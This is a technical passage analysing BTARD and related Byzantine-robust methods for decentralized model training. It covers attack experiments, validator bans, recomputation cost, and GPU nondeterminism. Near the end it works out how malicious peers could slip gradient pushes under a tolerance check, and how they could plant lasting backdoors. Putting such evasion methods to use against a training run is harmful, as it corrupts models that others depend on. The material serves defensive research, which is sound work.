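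In Gorbunov and colleagues' experiments, the peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps of the start of the attack. With strong clipping and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except ALIE. It needed two validators to recover reliably from ALIE.

No single clipping radius was best against every attack. Weak clipping left the model most exposed to the huge vectors of the sign-flipping and random-direction attacks. Strong clipping handled those attacks but was more vulnerable to ALIE, because a small τ makes CenteredClip behave like a median, which ALIE was designed to shift. Combining strong clipping with a validator protected against both kinds of attack.

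The model also took time to recover after the bans. Gorbunov and colleagues' advice on how long newcomers should wait implies that the slowest recovery took less than about 3.3% of the run (about 830 steps).

The experiments compared BTARD with three defences that rely on a trusted central server: the original CenteredClip, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median. All three failed against most of the attacks, and the coordinate-wise median did not converge even without attackers. These defences were at a disadvantage because they cannot ban anyone, so they faced seven attackers until the end of the run. The comparison is still the paper's best evidence that recomputation matters, because the original CenteredClip uses essentially the same averaging rule as BTARD and differs mainly in having no bans.

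### Later, rarer and fewer attacks

Gorbunov and colleagues then varied the attackers' behaviour, and in one set of runs the attackers waited until step 10,000 to attack. The results were similar, and strong clipping with two validators was again enough against every attack. But the model still had thousands of steps left to recover when the attacks began, and if the learning rate followed its schedule over all 25,000 steps, it was by then at about 65% of its starting value. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attackers who wait until the last few steps.

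In another set of runs, the attackers sent false gradients only at every tenth step. They stayed in the run about ten times as long, as expected, but one validator was now enough against all the attacks, including ALIE, with either clipping radius. The attackers still sent as many false gradients on average, so these runs suggest that spreading them out makes them less harmful, presumably because honest updates repair some of the damage in between.

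One validator was also enough when only three of the sixteen peers were attackers, and all the attacks did much less damage. Faster bans can explain only part of this, since by the idealized calculation banning three attackers takes about 28 steps on average and banning seven takes 37. The three attackers also had much less influence on each averaged gradient.

### A language model on 16 and 64 machines

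In a more demanding test, Gorbunov and colleagues trained the language model ALBERT-large on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model learns to fill in hidden words and to tell whether two passages are in the right order. Sixteen cloud machines, each with one NVIDIA T4 graphics card, shared a batch of 4,096 examples, and each run took two to three days. The researchers used the variant of BTARD with additional gradient clipping because ALBERT's usual training recipe limits the length of gradients.

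Without attackers, BTARD raised the loss by at most 1.3%. Seven of the sixteen machines then attacked, starting at either step 1,000 or step 5,000, with one validator per step. The later start was harsher in one respect, because the learning rate rose over the first 5,000 steps and was at its peak when those attacks began. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but recovering took much less time than training to the same loss from scratch would have. The model recovered faster with strong clipping than with weak clipping.

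Gorbunov and colleagues did not try ALIE or IPM on ALBERT. Both attacks require the attackers to know what the honest peers are sending, and on separate machines that would take an extra round of all-reduce at every step. The ALBERT experiment therefore did not include the one attack that had needed a second validator in the image experiment. They also omitted the results for delayed gradients because that attack did little harm.

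Gorbunov and colleagues' largest test used 64 machines, of which 31 were attackers. Each machine processed a quarter as many examples as in the sixteen-machine tests, which kept the total batch the same, and there were four validators per step. They tested the two attacks that had worked best on sixteen machines, running each only once because of the expense. Sign flipping started at step 5,000 and distorted the loss most about 20 steps later. The random-direction attack started at step 1,000 and had a weaker but longer effect. In both runs, the peers banned all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about 150 steps.

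### Bans took longer than the arithmetic predicts

The reported 150 steps for seven attackers is an upper limit on most runs, not an average, so it doesn't contradict the idealized average of 37. The limit is very loose, though, since by the calculation the slowest of the seventy runs (seven attack settings, each with two clipping radii and five repeats) should have taken only about 80 steps.

The gap is clearer with 64 machines. The calculation gives an average of 51 steps and predicts that fewer than one run in a hundred will take at least 100, but both actual runs took that long.

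One possible reason is that the calculation keeps four validators until the last attacker is gone. If the run instead kept validators at one-sixteenth of the shrinking group, the average would rise to about 78 steps, and a run of 100 would be slow but not unusual. Late accusations or slow validators could add more. Two runs are too few to be sure, but a project planning its defences should allow for slower bans. If bans take two or three times as long as calculated, attackers who cheat at every step also send two or three times as many wrong gradients.

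### Attacks missing from the tests

In all six attacks, the attackers sent false gradients but otherwise mostly followed the protocol. The experiments did not include aggregators who return false averages while their allies cover for them, attackers who abort the random draw, or banned attackers who rejoin under new names. BTARD's defences against these attacks rest on proofs and heuristics.

The sixteen ALBERT machines all had the same model of graphics card, so those runs couldn't show whether honest peers with different hardware would accuse each other by mistake.

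Gorbunov and colleagues also judged the attacks by accuracy and loss, which can miss a backdoor. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of clothing with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, using an all-reduce in which participants pass data around a ring. Without a defence, a backdoor attack raised the error rate only from 19% to 20%, yet the backdoor worked 94% of the time. BTARD keeps the updates made before a ban, so attackers might plant a backdoor in their first hundred steps that remains after they are banned, even if the loss has returned to normal.

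The experiments also omit a newer attack. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* uses perturbations at right angles to the honest update to exploit CenteredClip's use of the previous update as a reference point. BTARD runs CenteredClip until it converges, so the starting point should matter less, and a validator who recomputed one of these gradients would find a mismatch. Experiments would be needed to measure how much harm the attack could do before the attackers were banned.

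The models in these experiments are now too small to be a good guide to how BTARD would perform at scale. ALBERT-large has only about 18 million parameters because it reuses the same weights in all its layers. The 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues trained over the internet is about 4,000 times larger.

### Related experiments since 2022

*Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) applied random recomputation to problems in which one set of variables is adjusted to lower a quantity and another to raise it, such as training a network against an opponent who alters its inputs. Gorbunov co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent test. A central server picks the validators and their targets. If a validator reports a mismatch, the server removes both the validator and its target without determining which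 was right, much as BTARD does when one peer removes another without proof.

Tupitsa and colleagues tested random checks on a mathematical game with 150 workers, 20 of them attackers, and one check per step. They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 workers, four of them attackers, and averaged three runs. The attacks included ALIE and IPM. Random checks gave the best results on the digits, but a method that used running averages of gradients and no recomputation came close. Recomputation therefore added little to a good averaging rule when only a fifth of the workers attacked. That share was much smaller than in BTARD's main experiments, where bans seemed to matter most.

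*Bant* (2025) includes attacks on the same network and images that Gorbunov and colleagues used. An undefended version, trained with the Adam optimizer, reached 90.2% accuracy without attackers, 83.2% when half of the participants used IPM, and only 10%, the level of random guessing, when 40% used ALIE. Plain averaging can therefore fail completely under ALIE, at least with Adam, although Gorbunov and colleagues, citing Baruch and colleagues, had described ALIE as more harmful to medians and clipping than to a plain mean. This means that loosening the clipping is not a reliable defense against ALIE.

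Fang and colleagues tried to do without bans. In their method, BRACE, each participant sends only the sign of each gradient entry, and the group moves a weight up or down according to how many signs agree. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious participants, BRACE kept the error between 24% and 26% under eight attacks, compared with 24% when nobody attacked. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 89% to 2%. In a separate test on the clothing pictures, it withstood 40% malicious participants but failed at 45%. Fang and colleagues compared BRACE with six other methods, but not with BTARD. They also assumed that attackers alter only their gradients and average honestly, which BTARD does not assume.

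A more basic objection comes from work on models too large for one volunteer's machine. In pipeline-parallel training, each worker holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the worker with the next layers. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking a random sample of this work fails because some attacks damage the model within a few steps. In BTARD, clipping protects the model during the hundred or so steps it can take to ban an attacker, but pipeline workers pass on intermediate results without averaging them, so there is no similar protection. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) also concludes that methods based on explicit recomputation add surprisingly little overhead but do not extend to models split across machines.

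Dolatabadi and colleagues instead place trusted verifiers between the layers. The verifiers compare each worker's output with a running average of earlier outputs and ban workers who deviate too often. The system trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with up to 176 workers. It missed weak attacks more often than strong ones, but the weak attacks did less harm.

*Agora* (2026), a system for training language models over the internet, still uses a form of butterfly all-reduce but lets only machines run by its organiser, Pluralis, do the averaging. This is meant to stop unreliable volunteers from disrupting a round by leaving halfway through. It also prevents volunteers from returning a false average, but it requires trusting Pluralis.

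## Compute, bandwidth and waiting time

One or two validators among sixteen peers were enough to catch the attackers in BTARD's main experiments. A validator contributes no gradient while it is checking, so a run with n peers and m validators works at (n − m)/n of its full efficiency. With sixteen peers, one validator uses 6.25% of the computing power and two use 12.5%.

Using computing power for validation makes the batch smaller. In the image experiment, two validators would cut the batch from 128 pictures to 112 and make the averaged gradient about 7% noisier. The share of computing power used for validation also grows after bans if m stays the same. Once the peers have banned all seven attackers, two validators take up two-ninths of the remaining computing power, even though only honest peers remain. The peers can't tell that the last attacker has gone, so they can't stop checking, but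 they could go down to one validator.

If every participant must collect 20 approvals before its gradients are used, each does extra computation at the start. With one validator among sixteen peers, each participant computes about 320 unused gradients, or 1.3% of a 25,000-step run.

### The cost of an accusation

An accusation makes every peer recompute the target's gradient. With sixteen peers, this takes about as much computation as a whole training step, and training pauses until they finish.

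A group of b attackers can cause this delay at most b times, because every accusation ends with a ban for the accuser or the target. Honest peers neither send wrong gradients nor make false accusations, so each accusation removes at least one attacker. Seven attackers could waste about seven steps' worth of work, or 0.03% of a 25,000-step run.

In an open run, a banned attacker can return and make another false accusation, but in the sixteen-peer example it has to compute about 320 correct gradients to make the others waste about fifteen. The limit on accusations assumes that honest machines get identical results, but different graphics cards may not.

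### Hashes instead of gradients

Validators and peers who recompute a gradient after an accusation do not need to receive the original gradient. They recompute it from the batch seed and compare hashes.

The extra traffic comes mostly from the hashes. Each of the n peers broadcasts one hash for each of its n gradient parts, so each peer receives about n² hashes per step, regardless of the model's size. Including the gradient parts, total traffic per peer is O(d + n²), where d is the number of weights.

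The table compares the two terms for 32-byte hashes and four-byte gradient values. The gradient of ALBERT-large, the language model in BTARD's experiments, has about 18 million values.

| Peers | Hashes reaching each peer | Gradient data each peer sends, 18 million values | Gradient data each peer sends, 1 billion values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 kB | 135 MB | 7.5 GB |
| 1,000 | 32 MB | 144 MB | 8 GB |

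Each peer also receives as much gradient data as it sends. With sixteen peers, the hashes add negligible traffic for both ALBERT-large and a model with a billion weights. With 1,000 peers, they add 22% to the traffic for ALBERT-large and 0.4% for the larger model. They would equal the gradient data at about √d/2 peers, which is roughly 2,100 for ALBERT-large and 15,800 for the larger model.

These figures are slightly too low. Peers also broadcast a length and an inner product for every part, which increases the n² term by a quarter if each number takes four bytes. Some messages also reach the same peer more than once because peers relay broadcasts to one another.

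A very large run could avoid most of the hash traffic by using a hash tree, which BTARD doesn't do. Each peer would combine its hashes in pairs until one was left, then broadcast it. It would send each part to its aggregator along with the few hashes that link the part to the broadcast hash. With 1,000 peers, this would reduce hash traffic from 32 MB to about 0.35 MB per peer, although the 8 MB of lengths and inner products would remain.

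Comparing hashes works only when two calculations give exactly the same result. If validators have to accept small differences between graphics cards, they need the target's whole gradient, which is 72 MB for ALBERT-large.

### Waiting for other peers

Each time peers synchronize, they all wait for the slowest connection. A simple implementation of BTARD would synchronize them separately to average the gradients, draw the random direction and choose validators. Gorbunov and colleagues reduce this to two synchronization points per step. One comes just before the peers average their gradients. The other is in a background task that makes the random draw and runs the checks while peers compute their next gradients.

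Using one draw for both the random direction and the validators reduces the number to two. The second draw needed to hide the targets from dishonest aggregators could also run in the background and should add little to the training time.

The next training step depends on the draw, which sets the batch seeds and picks the validators, which skip their own gradients. To run the draw in the background anyway, peers could take their seeds from the previous draw, and a peer picked as a validator could abandon the gradient it had started. That peer would then have less time for its check.

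Late checks also take memory. By the time peer 12 recomputes the gradient that peer 5 sent in the first step, the peers have already updated their weights. They all have to keep the old weights until the check and any accusation are finished, because the draw can make any of them a validator and an accusation involves everyone. One old copy takes 72 MB for ALBERT-large and 4 GB for a model with a billion weights, though it can be kept in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card. Peers don't need the optimizer's earlier state, because calculating a gradient doesn't use it.

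### Measured time for CenteredClip

With the draw and the checks in the background, averaging with CenteredClip is the only part of BTARD that Gorbunov and colleagues count as lengthening a normal step. On the sixteen ALBERT machines, a full step took 28.56 seconds on average over 1,000 steps. They timed CenteredClip on an eight-core processor and on a single graphics card, an NVIDIA 1080 Ti:

| Passes | Processor | Share of the step | Graphics card | Share of the step |
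|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.362 s | 1.3% | 0.040 s | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.430 s | 1.5% | 0.042 s | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.601 s | 2.1% | 0.056 s | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.943 s | 3.3% | 0.085 s | 0.3% |

CenteredClip needed two or three passes with a clipping radius of 0.25, and five to ten with a radius of 0.125. During attacks, it needed two to three times as many. Gorbunov and colleagues put the worst case at under 4% of the step time. That is consistent with twenty passes, but tripling the upper figure of ten gives thirty. Each pass on the processor adds about 0.034 seconds, so thirty would take about 1.3 seconds, or 4.5% of the step time. This is still less than the 6.25% of computing power that one validator uses. Generating the random direction takes another 0.03 seconds on one of the ALBERT machines' graphics cards.

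Another figure in the same appendix doesn't fit these measurements. It divides the 28.56 seconds into 23.96 for communication and 4.60 for aggregation with CenteredClip, which would make aggregation 16% of the step and leave no time for computing gradients. The communication time also looks far too high, since each machine had a bandwidth of 1 GiB per second and could send its 135 MB in a fraction of a second. Most of the 23.96 seconds was probably spent computing gradients, and the 4.60 seconds may include sending data and waiting as well as clipping. BTARD could therefore add more delay than the timings of CenteredClip alone suggest.

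CenteredClip also takes a larger share of the step as more peers join. Each aggregator receives n pieces of length d/n, so its work stays about the same, while each peer's part of a fixed batch shrinks. If computing gradients takes 24 seconds with 16 peers, it would take 2.4 seconds with 160. Ten passes on the processor would then take a fifth of the step, ignoring communication, compared with about 2% on the graphics card. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend using the graphics card, which would otherwise be idle until the averaged gradient arrives.

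### Computing every gradient several times

A run can avoid wrong updates altogether if several peers compute each gradient before anyone uses it. In *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a central server assigns each gradient to 2s + 1 machines and accepts the majority answer, where s is the largest number of attackers the run has to withstand. At least s + 1 of the copies are honest, so the result is always correct, and the model is identical to one trained without attackers.

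Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme can guarantee this with fewer copies. With only 2s copies, s attackers could all send the same false gradient, and the server could not tell which half of the copies was correct. A second version of DRACO gives machines overlapping sets of gradients and has each one send a single combined vector, from which the server works out which machines sent false results. It needs the same number of copies.

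DRACO's guarantee holds separately at every step, so it still works if the attackers change. Chen and colleagues picked new attackers at random for each step of their experiments, and BTARD's bans would be of little use in that situation. But DRACO needs a trustworthy server, and its workers have to compute all the copies even if nobody attacks.

How much recomputation slows training depends on how much of each step goes to computing gradients. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-152, a large image classifier, on 45 machines with five attackers, which requires eleven copies of each gradient. Computing time per step rose from 1.64 seconds to 20.81. Because communication with the server took 28 seconds even without a defence, the whole step rose only from 30 seconds to 68, or about 2.3 times as long. With the geometric median, a step took 254 seconds, including 212 for the server to calculate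 the median.

In another test, with fifteen machines and a smaller network, increasing the number of attackers from one to seven hardly changed the total training time. Chen and colleagues think the time spent on communication again hid the extra computing time. The ALBERT run probably spent most of its time computing gradients, so computing each one fifteen times would have made it many times slower.

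*DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number of copies by accepting some false results. Its server divides the machines into random groups that stay the same for the whole run. Every machine in a group computes the same gradient, and the server takes the group's majority answer. It then combines the groups' answers using a robust rule such as the median, which limits the effect of any group that attackers control.

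Rajput and colleagues tested groups of three, again with five attackers among 45 machines. This triples the computation but not the communication, because each machine still sends one vector. Under the ALIE attack, an image classifier was 86.2% accurate with DETOX and the median, compared with 43.7% with the median alone. The server also had fewer vectors to process, so steps could be up to three times faster despite the extra gradients. The proof of robustness requires larger groups, with at least 3 + 2·log₂(b) machines each, where b is the number of attackers. For five attackers, this means nine machines per group, because the number must be odd.

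Small groups give little protection when nearly half of the machines are attackers. Two attackers in a group of three can outvote the honest machine. If 45 machines include five attackers and are divided randomly into fifteen groups, the attackers control an average of 0.4 groups. If fifteen machines include seven attackers, they control an average of 2.2 of the five groups, so their share of the groups is almost as large as their share of the machines.

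The next table compares the three schemes, with one BTARD validator for every fifteen peers. The numbers of wrong gradients in BTARD come from the idealized detection formula, applied to a group that doesn't change.

| Scheme | Gradients computed per gradient used | Wrong results with 5 attackers among 45 | Wrong results with 7 attackers among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTARD | 1.07 | About 17 per attacker before a ban | About 26 per attacker before a ban |
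| DETOX, groups of three | 3 | About 0.4 of 15 votes at every step | About 2.2 of 5 votes at every step |
| DRACO | 11 with 5 attackers, 15 with 7 | None | None |

BTARD's random checking always requires fewer gradients than DRACO. BTARD computes two gradients for each one it uses when half of the peers are validating, which is the most it allows, while DRACO needs three to withstand a single attacker. But BTARD lets some wrong gradients into the model before it catches the peers that sent them.

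Full replication would be most useful near the end of a run, when attackers have little to fear from a ban. Gupta and Vaidya's reactive redundancy limits the extra copies to randomly chosen steps, but a run could use them in the final steps instead. With fifteen peers, seven of them attackers, computing every gradient fifteen times in the last 100 of 25,000 steps would add about 5.6% to the total work. This would not undo the effects of earlier wrong gradients, but it would prevent attackers from waiting until those last 100 steps to cheat.

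## Recomputed gradients that differ on different hardware

DRACO's majority vote and BTARD's hashes rely on honest machines getting exactly the same gradient from the same weights and batch. Machines with different graphics cards usually get slightly different gradients, because the cards round their results and can do the calculations in a different order, which changes the rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Both orders round correctly at every step. Real computers also round after each addition, but they keep more digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format).

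Computing a gradient takes billions of additions, and a graphics card splits each long sum among many threads before combining the partial sums. The order of additions varies between cards because software divides the work differently for cards with different numbers and sizes of processing units, and because different memory delays change the order in which the pieces run (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*). *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adds that the arrangement of numbers in memory can change the order even on a single card.

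Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a training run exactly on one type of GPU by using the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, but three types of GPU produced three different models. The differences start out tiny. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of NVIDIA GPU and found that the results of one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, typically differed by between one part in a million and one part in a hundred thousand. Differences this small hardly matter for training, but a single changed bit produces a completely different hash.

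### False accusations in BTARD

BTARD cannot tolerate such differences because its validators compare hashes exactly. Gorbunov and colleagues rely on "calculations with identical results" to make honest peers agree about bans.

Suppose sixteen honest peers use one validator per step, and one check in 1,000 gives a false mismatch. Over 25,000 steps, each peer would be drawn for checking about 1,560 times and falsely accused about 1.6 times. Since every accusation ends in a ban, the run would lose an honest peer about every 1,000 steps and have only two left after about 14,000 steps.

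With mixed hardware, mismatches would be much more common than that. A gradient for ALBERT-large has 18 million entries, and one different bit in any of them causes a mismatch. If eight peers have one type of card and eight have another, the validator and its target have different cards in 53% of checks, so there would be an accusation about every second step.

The peers would then disagree about whom to ban. Those with the target's type of card would reproduce the target's hash and ban the accuser, while the others would get the accuser's result and ban the target. BTARD has no vote to settle this. The two groups would average different sets of gradients from then on, and the run would split into two models.

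The peers might not reach the first recomputation, because aggregators check the lengths and inner products that other peers publish, and the formal algorithm requires these to match exactly too.

The peers' copies of the model could also diverge. Each peer applies the averaged gradient to its own weights, and the ALBERT runs did this with LAMB, an optimizer that scales each layer's update using the lengths of two vectors. Computing each length requires a long sum, which different cards may add in different orders, so they could end up with slightly different weights and then compute different gradients from them. Fixing the order of these sums would add little computing time, since the optimizer does far less arithmetic than the gradient calculation.

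### Making every card add in the same order

A project could require everyone to use the same graphics card and software, but this would exclude most volunteers. Gensyn, a company building a network for decentralized machine learning, wrote a library called RepOps that makes different cards add numbers in the same order. Arun and colleagues describe how it works.

Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many terms. RepOps lets a card calculate different entries in parallel, since the entries don't depend on each other, but makes it add the terms of each entry one at a time. The library also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

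The fixed order leaves part of the card idle, especially when the matrices are small. For large matrices, multiplication took about 35% longer than NVIDIA's own software on a T4 card and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090. For matrices with 256 rows and columns, it took about three times as long. The table shows the extra time for complete training steps, using the worst batch size in each case:

| Graphics card | DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | Llama (1 billion parameters) |
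|---|---|---|
| T4, 16 GB | 258% | 374% |
| A100, 40 GB | 312% | 67% |

In BTARD, every peer would have to use the slower operations for every gradient, because any peer might be checked. A run training the Llama model would lose 79% of its speed on T4 cards, which the ALBERT runs used, and 40% on the A100. Using one of sixteen peers as a validator takes 6.25% of the computing power, so making the checks repeatable would slow training much more than the checks themselves do.

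RepOps currently supports only 32-bit arithmetic, so a project that uses it gives up the extra speed of 16-bit training as well. It also covers only one card per participant. Arun and colleagues leave the order in which several cards combine their results to future work. This would be a problem for peers with eight cards each, such as those in Covenant-72B. It matters less for the averaging between peers, because a single BTARD aggregator averages each part and sends everyone the same numbers.

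### Rounding, with a record of close calls

Rounding the gradient coarsely before hashing it does not reliably remove small differences between cards, because two nearly equal numbers can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If two cards' results differ by a thousandth of the rounding step, each entry has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of rounding differently. Among 18 million entries, about 18,000 would round differently, so the hashes would never match.

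Srivastava and colleagues make such cases much rarer and record what happened in the rest. They do the calculations in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after every layer. Differences between cards usually affect only the digits that the rounding removes. With rounding alone, though, models trained on different cards still drifted apart in their tests.

The person training the model (the trainer) logs rounding directions for an auditor, who later repeats the training. Suppose both round to whole numbers, and the trainer gets 2.4999 where the auditor gets 2.5001. The trainer rounds down to 2 and logs "down", so the auditor also rounds down to 2. But if the trainer gets 2.9999 and the auditor gets 3.0001, the auditor would get 4 instead of 3 by following an instruction to round up. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" whenever a value is close to a number the format can represent, and the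 auditor rounds as usual.

This gave identical results on an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti, in every pairing. The tests covered full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the increase to writing and reading the log, so the figures may not include all the time added by 64-bit arithmetic. On consumer cards, 64-bit arithmetic is many times slower than 32-bit.

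One step of ResNet-50 produced about 456 million log entries, of which the auditor needed about 25. Packing five entries into each byte and compressing the file reduced the log to 91–96 MB. The GPT-2 log came to 18–20 MB, compared with 468 MB for the gradient. When the researchers rounded away five more bits, the auditor needed no corrections in either test, although training took longer.

A BTARD target could hash its log before the draw and send it only if a validator needed it. But the log grows with the batch, while the gradient stays the same size. The GPT-2 test used only 512 tokens (pieces of text) per step, whereas each peer in the ALBERT runs processed up to 131,072. At that batch size, a GPT-2 log would be about 5 GB, eleven times the size of the gradient, and every peer would have to write one at every step.

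The method also relies on differences between cards staying within the extra digits. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this. Srivastava and colleagues chose their limits from tests on standard layers, so a new card or layer might need new limits.

A dishonest trainer could also choose which way to round values near a rounding boundary. With about 21 corrections in a GPT-2 step, a trainer who knew which graphics card the auditor used could choose among about two million versions of the result. All of them would come from the correct data and differ only in the last digits of a few intermediate values. Srivastava and colleagues therefore think the trainer couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, but they leave a full analysis to future work. An auditor should also reject a logged rounding direction when the value the auditor computed is not near a boundary.

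### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to let honest machines disagree slightly. With a tolerance t, the validator accepts a gradient if

length of (submitted − recomputed) ≤ t · length of recomputed

Everyone can then use ordinary, fast software, but the validator needs the target's whole gradient. The target can send it after the draw, and the validator can check it against the published hashes. For ALBERT-large, this adds 72 MB per check, or about 1.1 GB if an accusation required all fifteen other peers to see the gradient.

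A sketch, or short numerical summary, would be much smaller. BTARD doesn't include one, but its peers already draw random directions and publish inner products. Once the peers had fixed their hashes, they could draw 100 directions for each part of the gradient. The target would publish its inner products, and the validator would compare them with its own. The differences would usually give the length of the error in each part to within about 7%. With sixteen parts, the sketch would take 6.4 kB. Generating the directions would take about three seconds on a T4, based on the time Gorbunov and colleagues report for one direction.

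The target could lie about these numbers, so each aggregator would have to check them against the part it had received. Aggregators allied with an attacker would let false numbers through, so the validator would need to see in full the parts they handled.

### Setting the tolerance from honest runs

Yao and colleagues designed TAO to check the output of finished models running on other people's hardware. They ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU (the A100, H100, RTX 6000 and RTX 4090). For every operation, they compared the results from each pair of GPUs entry by entry and recorded the distribution of the differences. At each point of the distribution, they set the limit to three times the highest value recorded, to leave a safety margin. A result therefore fails if too many of its entries are moderately wrong, even if none exceeds the limit for the largest difference.

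They also calculated limits from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If a card adds k numbers and each operation has a relative rounding error of at most u, the total error is at most about

k · u · (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

For 32-bit numbers, u is about 0.00000006, so the limit for a million numbers is about 6% of that sum. Because rounding errors partly cancel, a statistical version of the limit replaces k with 4√k, which reduces the 6% to about 0.02%. This version holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. The differences measured in language models were smaller still, 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

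Yao and colleagues then tried to change the models' answers by altering intermediate results without exceeding the limits. With the measured limits they never succeeded, even after allowing for the factor of three. With the statistical limits, they succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The worst-case limits are mathematically sound, but they still allowed changes to up to 59% of answers from BERT-large, an older language model, among the answers that were already closest to changing.

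TAO also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, but a volunteer run would need stronger evidence. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 75 false accusations in 25,000 checks. To be reasonably confident of fewer than one false accusation in 25,000 checks, a project would need about 75,000 checks of honest work with no false alarms. It would also have to make its own measurements, because TAO's experiments did not cover gradients or attackers who keep pushing a model in the same direction for thousands of steps.

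The tolerance also depends on the number format. Many language models train in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so gradients from honest peers could differ much more than in TAO's 32-bit tests.

### One mismatch or several

The tolerance for differences between gradients has to be narrow enough to catch small attacks but wide enough that honest peers aren't banned. SENTINEL, the system in which trusted verifiers monitor the layers of a model split across machines, doesn't ban a worker for a single small deviation. Dolatabadi and colleagues set its thresholds during a warm-up period with only honest workers, then keep adjusting them to hold the false alarm rate below a chosen level, such as 1%. The verifier immediately bans a worker whose deviation is more than 100 times the threshold. Smaller violations add to a count, and the verifier bans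 the worker when the count reaches five. The count drops by one after 100 consecutive steps without a violation.

If BTARD banned a peer only at its fifth mismatch, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would rarely get an honest peer banned. But in the earlier example with seven attackers and one validator, each attacker could send about 133 wrong gradients before a ban, instead of 27. Lowering a peer's mismatch count after 100 clean checks would make this worse, because an attacker that cheated rarely enough might never reach five.

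Judging a mismatch by its size is safer. Most of the attacks in BTARD's experiments would produce differences thousands of times larger than rounding does, so peers could still ban immediately for those and apply the more lenient rule only to mismatches near the threshold.

Peers also need a way to settle accusations near the threshold. If the tolerance is 1%, one peer might measure a difference of 0.99% and another 1.01%, and they would ban different peers. TAO settles its closest cases by a vote of a committee with an honest majority. BTARD could have all its peers sign and broadcast their verdicts, then follow the majority.

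If an honest validator accuses only when the difference is clearly above the tolerance, all the honest peers will agree with it. They will also agree to reject an attacker's accusation against an honest target, whose difference is well below the tolerance. The vote can be close only when one attacker accuses another, and then either verdict removes an attacker.

### Small pushes that pass every check

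Any change to a gradient can lead to a ban when the hashes have to match exactly, but if the checks allow a tolerance, an attacker can make changes small enough to pass every check for the whole run.

Suppose the tolerance is 1%, seven of sixteen peers are attackers, and a single peer's gradient is ten times as long as the true mean gradient because of the noise from its small batch. Each attacker can add a vector a tenth as long as the true mean. If all seven push in the same direction, they shift the average by

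7/16 × 1% × 10 ≈ 4.4%

of the true mean at every step. CenteredClip won't reduce this, because the altered gradients are almost exactly as long as honest ones. The shift depends on the tolerance and the amount of noise:

| Tolerance | One gradient is 10 times the true mean | One gradient is 100 times the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 0.44% | 4.4% |
| 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.04% |

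A push of 4.4% directly opposite the true gradient slows training slightly but doesn't stop it. But as the model improves, the true gradient shrinks while the noise remains. Once a single gradient is about 230 times as long as the true gradient, a 1% tolerance lets attackers cancel all further progress.

For a loss with one sharply curved valley, this leaves the model with a loss above the minimum by at most

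(δ · t · σ)² / 2μ

where σ is roughly the length of one peer's gradient near the minimum and μ measures the curvature. With seven attackers among sixteen peers and t = 1%, the limit is about 0.00001 · σ²/μ. Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound for averaging rules that ignore the past is on the order of δσ²/μ, which is tens of thousands of times larger, ignoring constants. Even a loose tolerance therefore removes most of the damage that attackers could do if nobody recomputed anything.

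Some of the harm may not show up in the loss. Changing the weights in some directions barely affects the loss, so honest gradients don't correct shifts in those directions. If the true mean kept its length for 25,000 steps, shifts of 4.4% of that length per step in one such direction would add up to about 1,100 times that length, before scaling by the learning rate. Seven attackers who send detectably false gradients can shift the result by a total of about 9.3τ before the last ban. If τ is as long as a single gradient, that total is 93 times the length of the true mean, and attackers who stay below the tolerance would exceed it after about 2,100 steps.

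If the check allows for small differences between hardware, attackers can hide small changes to their gradients within that tolerance. The same problem occurs on a larger scale when each peer trains on private data, because honest gradients then differ more.

### Narrowing the gap

Larger batches reduce the shift. If each peer processes four times as many examples, the noise in its gradient halves, and the largest shift in the first example falls from 4.4% to 2.2%.

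A run could also require exact matches between peers with the same type of card and use the tolerance only for other pairs. If sixteen peers have four types of card, four of each, the validator has the same type as its target in 20% of checks. An attacker making small pushes would then be banned if an honest validator with the same type of card was assigned to check it, though this would take about five times as long as if every check were exact. But only owners of the same type of card could confirm the accusation, and three attackers among the four could outvote the honest one. An attacker could also claim to have a card that nobody else owns to avoid exact checks.

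The most general defence is to look for a bias that persists over time. If rounding differences point in random directions, they partly cancel, and after k checks their sum is only about √k times as long as one of them. A steady push grows in proportion to k. For the push to be three times as long as the accumulated rounding differences, the peers need about

k = 9 · (length of one rounding difference / length of the push)²

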